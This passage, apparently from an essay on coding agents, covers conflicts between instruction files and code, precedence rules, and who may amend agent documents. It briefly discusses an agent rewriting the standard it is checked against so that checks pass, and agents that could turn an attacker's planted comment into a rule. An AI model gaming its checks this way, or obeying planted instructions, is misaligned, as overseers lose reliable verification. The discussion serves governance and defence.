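The standard in the other experiment also doesn't fit the account neatly. It was in a file called STYLE.md, which the task told agents to read, so it presumably reached them as tool output, just as the code did, yet they followed it. Agents may have treated the file as having the task's authority, or they may find a written sentence easier to follow than a pattern they have to infer from code. Mohammadi and colleagues don't settle the cause. Tool output doesn't always rank last, either. Saebo and colleagues put arguments in code comments and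 got some agents to break rules in AGENTS.md. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how agents respond to the same sentence in a context file, in a document they have to open, and in a code comment.

*Harness-IF* tested which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows when they appear in different places, using 916 runs with nine older models. System prompts, project files such as AGENTS.md and the user's own request tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions came last at 4.56. The test used only four pairs of instructions and didn't include code, and only six of the nine models showed this order individually. Still, it suggests that a team should put a precedence rule in a project file rather than a skill, and that a user can't count on a request in the prompt to override the project file.

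### A test command that ran no tests

The researchers invented the conflicts in both of those experiments. Mehtiyev and colleagues instead used three stale lines from real projects: pyflow's test command, a line in cog that gives the location of some code, and a procedure in aghub for adding a component. They planted small bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them with the line left stale, corrected or removed. They did 732 runs, covering 22 tasks with five to seven repeats of each combination.

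The pyflow case shows how a failed check can look like a successful one. The documented command was `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. In a typical run:

1. The agent finds the bug and fixes it.
2. To check the fix, it runs the documented command and pipes the output through `tail`, a program that shows only the last few lines.
3. The test program can't find the folder, runs no tests and exits with an error.
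4. By default, the shell reports only whether the last program in the chain succeeded. That program is `tail`, which did, so Claude Code records the call as successful.
5. The agent reads in the output that no tests ran, looks for the right folder and tries again.

In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error. Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command and in none of its 40 runs with the correct one. Sonnet also used about two more tool calls per run with the stale command (7.8 instead of 5.8), though this difference is uncertain because the researchers made many comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show whether the stale command hindered it.

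Whether a stale line mattered depended mostly on the task. Agents used the old test path in 78 of 80 runs, because every fix ends with running the tests. They used the old folder from the procedure in 55 of 80 runs. They used the old code location in none of 84 runs, because no task needed it. When the bug report named the correct module, Sonnet still searched the procedure's old folder in 12 of 20 runs.

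Across all three versions of the lines, agents fixed the bug in 724 of 732 runs and never edited an instruction file. Agents used a stale path in 133 runs, but only 21 of those ended with a report that mentioned the problem, and none of the reports suggested correcting the line. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its fix, and it mentioned this in 17 of them. In another 20, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the task was only to fix a bug, but if the agent doesn't mention the stale line, the next agent will run into the same problem.

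These were small bugs in three projects, tested with models from one company, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. Mehtiyev and colleagues usefully point out that a missing path, unlike a stale convention, can be detected without deciding whether the document or the code is right. The agent has to use the new folder whatever the precedence rule is. The team needs a report, and a harness that treats "no tests ran" as a failure.

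### Giving the code precedence

Running the code doesn't settle a conflict over conventions, because code that follows either version usually runs. Xu and Wu tested an extra sentence that tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever the documentation differs, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. They put this sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project.

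The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. In every run, both agents reported the conflicts they had found. Agents in the test-command study rarely mentioned a stale line without being asked, so the request to report conflicts is probably the most useful part of the sentence. It is also safe whether the document or the code is right.

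The other part is riskier. The file was always the outdated side in these projects only because the researchers defined it that way. The same files could equally belong to a team that has just adopted a new rule and hasn't converted its old code. The 90.1% of choices that matched the file would then be correct, and the sentence would cut correct choices to 8.6% at most.

Such cases aren't rare. Ghimire and Damian found that existing code already broke nearly a fifth of dependency rules on the day the rules were written. If the code took precedence over the document, an agent in the project that is removing the MUI library would keep importing it. Each new import would make MUI look more like the project's convention, so the ban would never take effect.

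The harm can be more serious than an unwanted library. The online shop's rewritten requirement protects carts in a payment dispute. If an old clean-up job deletes disputed carts anyway, an agent following a code-first rule would copy the fault when writing a similar job for guests' carts, and both jobs would then destroy evidence.

How well each approach works depends on how often the file, rather than the code, is outdated. The table applies Xu and Wu's rates to three hypothetical teams, assuming that agents behave the same way whichever one is outdated. It gives ranges because some of the 8.6% of choices that didn't match the code may have matched the file.

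| Conflicts in which the file is outdated | Choices the team wants, with no precedence rule | Choices the team wants, with code first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 82% to 83% |
| 50% | 47% | 46% to 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 9% to 17% |

Each approach works well for one team and badly for another, and both work about equally poorly for teams in between. Xu and Wu recommend that agent makers put code-first precedence into the system prompt, where it would apply to every user. That seems premature until it has been tested on rules that people still want.

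Code-first precedence is a fair choice for naming styles, because consistent code is easier to read and to convert later, and the agent reports every conflict, so a person can correct a copied fault. The argument is weaker for money or customers' data, where the fault may do harm before anybody reads the report. The sentence did prevent rewrites, but that doesn't depend on code-first precedence. An instruction not to change existing code beyond what the task needs might have the same effect, though nobody has tested it here.

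### Different precedence for rules and descriptions

A better approach is to treat rules and descriptions differently. If a description and the code disagree, the description is wrong. But existing code that breaks a rule is no evidence that people have stopped wanting the rule. Xu and Wu imply this distinction when they suggest training models to check descriptions against the code, but their sentence doesn't state it.

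The distinction is also why ranking sources only by authority is a mistake. OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, has a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level, which determines which instruction applies in a conflict. As Xu and Wu note, the Model Spec gives tool output no authority of its own. That is sensible for commands, because text in a file shouldn't be able to redirect an agent. But whether a project uses React 18 or React 19 is a question of fact. The code is the best evidence about it, and an agent can accept that evidence without treating text in the code as instructions.

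For a team, the precedence rule in its context file might read:

If the document's description of the code is out of date, the agent should go by the code. If existing code breaks a rule in the document, the agent should follow the rule in new code and change the existing code only if the task requires it. It should list every disagreement in its final message, with the file and line. If it can't tell which side is current and a mistake would be hard to undo, it should leave that part unfinished and ask.

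Telling rules from descriptions is the hard part, because a line like the one about print() could be either, and Zarzycki's study suggests that language models don't sort such lines reliably. The document's author usually knows which one a line is, so it helps to put rules and descriptions under separate headings from the start.

Following a rule only in new code can also cause faults where new and old code meet. If the rule requires whole cents but an existing function expects euros, passing it 500 for a five-euro item makes the price 500 euros. The agent has to convert the amount before calling the function, or ask. This may be why Claude Code followed the file's conventions on money less than half the time. Configuration was the only other kind of convention it followed less than half the time.

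A rule can also be out of date if people have changed their minds. The project's history may show this, but the rule's wording and the code will not.

### A decision procedure

An agent or a reviewer who finds a disagreement can work through three steps.

1. Classify the statement. Ask whether a change to the code could make it false or could only break it. If the tests move, "The tests are in `tests/ifds`" becomes false. If somebody adds an operation that leaves no audit record, the rule that requires one is broken but still stands. If the wording fits both readings, leave the question open until the next step.
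2. Look for the change that caused the disagreement. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed a line, and `git log -S` finds commits that added or removed a piece of text. The commit message or the discussion of the change may give the reason.
3. Follow one side and report the disagreement, or stop and ask. If the history shows that somebody decided the matter, follow that decision. If it doesn't, go by the code for a description and by the document for a rule, provided that a mistake would be easy to undo. Otherwise, ask.

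Here is how this works for some of the disagreements discussed so far, with a plausible history filled in for the print and cart examples:

| Disagreement | What the history shows | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The test command names a missing folder | The tests moved in July | Runs the tests in the new folder and reports the line |
| The file prescribes print, and the code uses logging | The team converted every module after somebody wrote the line | Uses logging and reports the line as stale |
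| The file bans MUI, and the code imports it in 74 places | The imports are older than the ban, and a note explains that the team is removing MUI | Avoids MUI in new code and leaves the old imports alone |
| The requirement protects disputed carts, and the clean-up job deletes them | The legal department added the protection after somebody wrote the job | Protects disputed carts in new code and reports the old job as urgent |
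| The requirement sets a limit of 30 days, and the code uses 60 | A developer changed the code in December and gave no reason | Leaves the limit alone and asks |

The last row shows why the newer of the document and the code shouldn't automatically take precedence. The December change is more recent than the requirement, but it could be an unrecorded decision or a mistake. If the longer period was deliberate and the agent changes the limit back to 30, the shop will delete carts that customers still want. A conversion of every module, reviewed by several people, is much better evidence of a decision than one changed number. A change that an earlier agent made without being asked may show only what that agent preferred.

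OpenAI's current guidance to its models also favours asking. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the revision leaves the chain of command essentially unchanged but adds a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The revision tells models to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. It also warns against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants, which is what an agent does if it silently treats a rule as obsolete.

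But a team can't assume that its agent will stop. In a related test, Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required and recorded whether the agent reported that it was blocked. Claude Opus reported this in all eight runs, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex and GLM-5.2 in OpenCode never reported it. Haiku created the missing file itself in three runs. The test covered missing facts rather than conflicts, and none of the agents was told to ask, so the rates may be higher with a precedence rule like the one above. It would still be wise to plant a harmless conflict and see what the agent does. For the few requirements where a wrong guess can't be undone, a hook can block changes to the linked code until a person approves them.

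When nobody is available to answer, the agent can leave out the disputed part and finish the rest of the task. Its report should identify the statement, the conflicting code and the change it found in the history, so that whoever has the authority to correct the document doesn't have to repeat the search.

Nobody has tested this procedure, and searching the history may not be worth the time on a small task. Researchers could test it on Xu and Wu's projects by giving half of them a history in which the team deliberately moved the code away from the file, and the other half a history in which the team adopted the rule after writing the code. Agents that use the procedure well should follow the code in the first half and the file in the second.

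## Who may change the document

When the document and the code disagree, somebody may have to correct the document. In many projects, agents already make some of these corrections, though records of who makes them are incomplete.

### Who changes it now

Zarzycki counted 106,279 commits that changed the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of popular open-source projects up to October 2026. In about 26,000 of them (24.5%), the commit message or the author's email address contained the signature of one of seven coding agents, usually a line at the end of the message that credits the agent as a co-author.

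A commit has a marker only if a tool or a person adds one, and tools differ in whether they do so by default. Among repositories with rules about commit messages, 7.5% ban crediting an AI, and fewer require it. Two projects that use agents equally can therefore leave very different records. Most of the projects counted also use the same marker. Of those with a marked commit among their latest 100 commits, 88.0% had a Claude marker. That figure may be slightly off, because Yang and colleagues found other companies' models adding Claude's name to their work.

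The 24.5% is therefore a lower bound on commits made with an agent's help. It isn't a lower bound on text written by agents, because a person may dictate a rule word for word and have the agent save it. An unmarked commit may also contain an entire file written by an agent. In 15.8% of projects with instructions, the text is identifiable as an agent's because it matches the output of a command such as Claude Code's `/init`, which has the agent draft the file.

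Other text comes from outside the project. In 44 projects, the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had added a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) studied files that assign recurring jobs to agents on GitHub. Of 365 projects that used such files, 108 took at least one from another repository.

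None of these figures show who approved the text. A person may have read all of a marked commit or none of it. In Zarzycki's census, 52.7% of projects with instruction files include rules about the files themselves, but it is unclear how many of those rules limit who may edit the files.

### Four ways to divide the authority

Teams can choose from four broad arrangements. In the fourth, an aim is a statement of what people want to achieve, such as not keeping customers' data longer than necessary.

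| Arrangement | Where it works best | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only people edit | Short documents about lasting, serious decisions | People fall behind, and agents keep following outdated statements |
| Agents propose and people approve | Lessons from a failure that an agent has just met | Reviewers approve proposals without thinking about them |
| Agents edit and people audit | Large amounts of text that anyone can compare with the code | Other agents act on a bad edit before a person finds it |
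| Authority depends on whether a statement is an aim, a rule or a description | Documents that keep the three apart | Somebody puts a statement in the wrong group |

*Mind the Intent Gap* uses the first arrangement, in which people write the statement of intent and freeze it while the agent builds. This is manageable for one change at a time but gets harder as agents speed up. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which one engineer ran six to eight agents in parallel and got about 1,000 commits a week, more than the engineer could review directly. If one commit in fifty required a change to the document, that engineer would have to write twenty edits a week.

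The second arrangement is used at dotnet/runtime, the repository for Microsoft's .NET platform. One agent investigates failing tests every 12 hours and files issues, and a second tries to fix them. Each day, a third reads the other agents' work and the maintainers' comments, then drafts changes to the agents' instructions. Khelifi and colleagues recount that maintainers once rejected an agent's attempt to modify a platform-specific cryptography test. The third agent then proposed a rule that sends such cases to the people responsible for that area. Its attempt to submit the change failed, so the proposal remained as an issue until a reviewed pull request put it into effect.

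This is about as well as the arrangement can work, because the agent noticed a gap, people closed it, and the new rule gave agents less freedom. But an agent that turns comments into proposed rules could also turn an attacker's comment into one. Only 9.4% of the workflow files that Khelifi and colleagues labelled contain an explicit defence against planted instructions, so the person who approves the proposal may be the last safeguard.

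Spec Kit, GitHub's tool for spec-driven development, has a more formal version. Its agent writes a "constitution" of project principles. The sample amendment procedure in the documentation hosted by Mintlify calls for a pull request, a concrete use case, approval from a named role or team, a new version number and updates to every template that depends on the text. The numbering has a weakness, because removing a principle counts as a major change but relaxing a constraint counts as only a minor one. If a rule requires a second person to approve refunds above €100, raising the threshold to €1 million would be a minor change, even though it would nearly abolish the rule. A team therefore shouldn't use the version number to decide how carefully to review a change.

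The template also leaves the approver's name blank. In one copy of the command, skills.sh's *speckit constitution*, the agent infers a value from the repository for any blank the user leaves. The agent could then suggest who approves its own amendments, so a person should fill in the approver's name.

### When agents edit and people audit

OpenAI has published the fullest account of the third arrangement, in a February 2026 post also called *Harness Engineering*. Ryan Lopopolo describes how Codex wrote everything in a product of about a million lines of code, including the first AGENTS.md, the documentation and the tools that check it. People set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the results. They may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

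The team first tried one large AGENTS.md. It filled up with stale rules, people stopped maintaining it, and a program couldn't easily check it. They replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of smaller documents. Automatic checks confirm that these documents are up to date and link to each other. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for text that no longer matches the code's behavior and opens pull requests to fix it.

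Lopopolo justifies so little human review by arguing that agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is convincing for a wrong folder name, but a wrong rule does more damage. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, or about 70 a week, so a bad rule could already have influenced dozens of changes if an audit caught it after a week. Lopopolo gives no figures for how often the agents' edits to the documents were wrong, and says that the team doesn't yet know how well such a codebase stays coherent over years.

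The gardening agent's method of comparing the text with the code is the right way to correct descriptions, but it can wrongly change requirements. Suppose the online shop's clean-up job deletes carts in a payment dispute, which the requirement forbids. An agent that makes the documents match the code would remove the protection for disputed carts from the requirement, and every later check would pass. The post doesn't specify whether OpenAI's agent treats rules differently from descriptions.

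### Giving agents part of the document

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a simple version of the fourth arrangement. A first agent expands the user's request into a list of features, over 200 in one example, each with a description, steps for testing it and a field called `passes`. In later sessions, a coding agent implements the features one at a time. It may change the `passes` field to record that a feature works, but it may not change anything else in the list.

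At this stage the restriction is only an instruction in the prompt, which says it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", according to a summary by ZenML. The engineers chose JSON, a strict data format, because their models overwrote it less often than Markdown. But according to the notes on a talk at AI Engineer (2026), the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. A short program that rejects any change outside the `passes` field would prevent them.

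The agent still evaluates its own work, since it decides when a feature passes. Anthropic later described a design with separate agents for planning, building and evaluating, which solves part of this problem. A person also has to check the original list, because if the first agent misunderstands the request, every later session will inherit the mistake, and the restriction on changing the list will prevent those sessions from correcting it.

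Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, instead separates guidance it has approved from obligations it enforces, according to the account that Davis and colleagues analysed. A team that made a similar distinction could accept changes to guidance quite freely and let only a few people change obligations.

### Why the agent being checked shouldn't rewrite the standard

Suppose an agent writes a clean-up job that deletes carts after 60 days, while the document requires 30. If the agent may edit both, it can correct the job or change the 30 to 60. A check that compares the code with the document passes either way, so a pass no longer shows that the job does what the shop wanted. An agent told to "make the document and the code agree" may change the document without intending to cheat, simply because that is the shorter edit. For the same reason, companies don't let employees approve their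 own expense claims.

It is unclear how often agents would do this. In the experiments with stale instructions from real projects, the agents never edited an instruction file, even when it was wrong. But their task was to fix a bug, and an agent whose task is to maintain the document might behave differently.

Having a second agent edit the document helps somewhat, because that agent has no unfinished work of its own to get through the check. However, if both agents use the same model, they may misread a rule in the same way, and the second may trust the first one's explanation. According to Davis and colleagues, different agents write and review changes at Docker, but a person still decides whether to merge them.

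The strongest reply is that an independent standard can still be wrong. If people take three months to correct a line, agents will follow the wrong line for that long, and a strict check will reject any that don't. Instructions can also become outdated when models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built resets into the harness. They had to reconsider that assumption with Claude Opus 4.5, even though nobody's wishes had changed.

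This reply works much better for descriptions than for rules. When agents change code faster, more descriptions become wrong, and people can't keep up. But faster code changes don't make the shop's managers change their minds about customers' privacy any faster. By Zarzycki's count, nearly half of the statements in an average project's instructions are descriptions or references. If agents maintained those, which need less human judgement, people would have about half as much text to look after.

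Agents should still be able to propose changes to the other half, because they are often the first to find that a rule doesn't work. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 99 practitioners who said they changed rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding another prohibition. An agent that has just made an error is well placed to draft the prohibition, and a person can decide whether one error justifies a permanent rule.

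Under this arrangement, an agent should change a description in the same commit as the code, so that no saved version contains a wrong description. A change to a rule should go into a separate pull request, and a person should approve it before any code is judged by the new wording. Otherwise, an agent could break a rule and remove it in the same pull request. Moving a statement from the rules to the descriptions also needs a person's approval, because it allows agents to rewrite the statement later.

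### People change standards to fit the code too

Rules can loosen even when agents aren't allowed to change them. In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015) watched professional software architects check five systems at four financial companies. Each architect drew the intended structure as boxes joined by arrows, then assigned parts of the code to the boxes. A tool showed every dependency in the code that had no arrow in the drawing. The architects could then change the code, reassign it to another box, or accept the dependency and add an arrow.

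At least four months later, they had removed fewer than half of the violations. Most who removed any preferred to change the drawing rather than the code.

The architects may have lowered the standard because changing the code was too much work, or they may have forgotten a legitimate dependency when they drew the diagram, in which case changing the drawing was correct. Buckley and colleagues found that architects used the drawings to explore their systems, so some of the changes were probably corrections. The study had too few participants to establish how common either reason is, but it shows that finding violations often doesn't lead to fixing them, even when only people are involved.

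A written reason helps to distinguish correcting a mistake in the document from relaxing a rule to avoid fixing code. The approver can ask whether the team would want the new rule even if no existing code broke the old one. If so, the change corrects a mistake that the code happened to reveal. If not, the team is changing the rule to save effort, which can be a good reason. A team with 107 files that import a banned library may sensibly decide that replacing it isn't worth the work. The team should then record that reason, and the person who accepts the drawbacks of keeping the library should be someone who will have to deal with them.

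### Who among the people decides

Requirements engineers handle these decisions through change control. The team agrees on a version of the requirements, called the baseline, which nobody may change informally. Anyone can request a change. Somebody works out what it would affect, and a named person or group then accepts, rejects or postpones it. In large projects this group is called a change control board. After a change is accepted, the team updates whatever depends on the changed requirement and tells the people who work from it.

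A small team doesn't need a board, but it does need to know whose approval counts. Being able to edit a file is a poor guide, because nearly every developer can do that. It makes more sense to go by who understands the subject and who answers for the consequences:

| Subject | Who should decide | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What the product does for its users | The customer, or a product owner acting for customers | Whether customers get a reminder before a cart expires |
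| How the code is organised and tested | The maintainer | Which folder contains the cart tests |
| Protection against attacks and leaks | The security or privacy owner | How long the shop keeps shopping data |
| Legal duties, budgets and the use of AI | The employer | Whether agents may read customers' records |

Some statements fall under two of these. Customers may want their carts kept for a year, while the privacy owner wants them deleted after a month. The team should decide in advance who settles such conflicts. In a company this will usually be the employer, which is legally responsible for the result but can't waive legal requirements. An open-source project may have no employer, in which case its maintainers have to settle the conflicts.

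A company can also divide authority between teams. Zenseact, which develops software for cars, has a centrally governed platform on which each team owns its agents and the knowledge they use. A central group can then protect company-wide rules without approving every team's test command.

GitHub can enforce some of this. A project can list owners for particular files and require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to them. Ownership applies to files rather than individual statements, so rules with different owners should be in different files. The check fails if an agent uses its owner's account, because GitHub records approvals from either under the same name. Agents should have their own accounts, without permission to approve changes to rules.

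*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called the Agent Governance Manifest that sets out more of these decisions for open-source projects. It sorts the parts of a project by risk and specifies what evidence a contributor must supply for each, what the contributor must personally confirm, and which conditions can hold up a change. The contributor's agent prepares the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer checks it and decides. The researchers had audited 50 GitHub repositories and found that most had general contribution rules but none combined these elements.

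In one test, 15 reviewers identified a change's exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with materials based on the manifest, compared with 15 of 37 without them. They rated the support they got at 6.14 out of 7 with the materials and 3.27 without. In a second test, 15 other people used the manifest to prepare 45 contributions. The main facts about risk and responsibility were correct in all 45, and 41 met the strict formatting rules.

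The improvement in labels is large but unsurprising, since the manifest exists to make that information easy to find. The test doesn't show that reviewers made better decisions or caught more faults. Still, reviewers need to know that a change is high-risk before they can send it to the right person, and most reviewers without the manifest got the label wrong. A team could apply the same idea to its intent document by giving the rules a higher risk level than the descriptions. The manifest itself should have the highest level, because anyone who can edit it can lower the level of everything else.

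AI companies have to make the same choice about the documents that govern their models, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic people have the final say. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with a constitution that explains its reasons, as it announced in *Claude's new constitution*. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 and changed some passages of the Model Spec as a result, while Anthropic asked earlier Claude models and outside experts to comment on its constitution. Anthropic's approach resembles the second arrangement, in which the model can comment but not decide. Both companies write the standard for their own products, so keeping the model from editing the text doesn't make the standard independent of the company.

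### One amendment, from 30 days to 90

Suppose customers of the online shop complain in January that carts they filled during the November sales have disappeared. The product owner wants to keep abandoned carts for 90 days instead of 30, and asks an agent to draft the amendment. The record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Delete an abandoned cart when it is at least 2,160 hours (90 days) old, instead of 720 hours (30 days) |
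| Reason | Customers return in January for carts that they filled in November |
| Rejected alternative | 60 days, because many of those carts would still disappear in early January |
| Approver | The privacy lead, after consulting the legal department |
| Unchanged | How the shop measures a cart's age, and the 365-day protection for disputed carts |
| Version | 5, replacing 4 |

If a developer has already raised the limit in the code to 60 days without approval, the proposal shouldn't cite that as evidence that 30 days is too short, because then anyone could justify changing a rule by breaking it first.

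The privacy lead needs to know how long the shop will keep the data. The clean-up job runs once a night, so a cart can be almost 31 days old before the job deletes it, and a copy can remain in a backup for another 35 days. The shop may therefore hold a customer's cart for about 66 days after the last change, and the amendment would raise this to about 126 days. If the shop's privacy notice promises deletion within 100 days, the privacy lead has to reject the amendment or have the notice changed first.

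Next, somebody follows the trace links. The clean-up job has to change. The code that records when a customer last changed a cart may look unaffected, but if it discards those records after 60 days, the job can't determine how old the remaining carts are. The link to the code for payment disputes also needs a quick check. Links won't lead to every copy of the number, so it is worth searching for "30 days", "720" and "one month" in context files, help pages and reminder emails.

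Spec Kit's "sync impact report" is a useful model for recording the results. It lists the files that depend on an amended principle and whether each has been updated. In one report, committed by Reimes, most entries are templates marked as updated, and one is a warning to review AGENTS.md. Copies of the Spec Kit command differ on how much the agent should change. In skills.sh's *speckit-constitution* (2026), the agent edits only the constitution, because the templates read the current text whenever they run. Where possible, it is better for other files to refer to the text in this way, since there are then fewer copies to update.

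The team should update the dates in the existing tests and add a new test. Under the old requirement, a cart last changed at 02:00 UTC on 1 March was due for deletion on 31 March. Now the job must keep it until 30 May, and must keep a cart changed one minute later until the following night. The new test should check that the job doesn't delete a 45-day-old cart. The team should run it before changing the job, when it should fail. If it passes, either the test doesn't work or the code wasn't following the old requirement. Eisele's change from 30 days to 90 went unnoticed because nobody had updated what the tests expected.

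An agent told never to remove a test will rightly refuse to remove the one that checks for deletion at 30 days, so the amendment should name that test and authorise its replacement.

The job runs every night, so if the shop announces the 90 days before the new code is live, the job will keep deleting carts that customers have just been promised. The shop should put the new code into service first or, once the privacy lead has approved the amendment, pause the job until the code is ready. Shortening the period would need even more care, because on the first night after a cut from 90 days to 30, the job would delete two months' worth of carts.

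The harness records which version each session loaded, so the team can list the running sessions that still have version 4. Sessions that aren't working on carts can continue. The others need a message with the old and new wording, and an instruction to revise their plans, code and tests. Scheduled agents need the new version before their next run. This includes agents that tidy the documentation, which might otherwise mistake the new wording for an error and change a help page back to 30 days.

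A later summary may omit the message about the amendment. As a fallback, the team can block any change to the linked code from a session with version 4 until somebody has compared the change with version 5. After the first night under the new limit, the privacy lead or a developer should check in the log that the job deleted no cart less than 90 days old.
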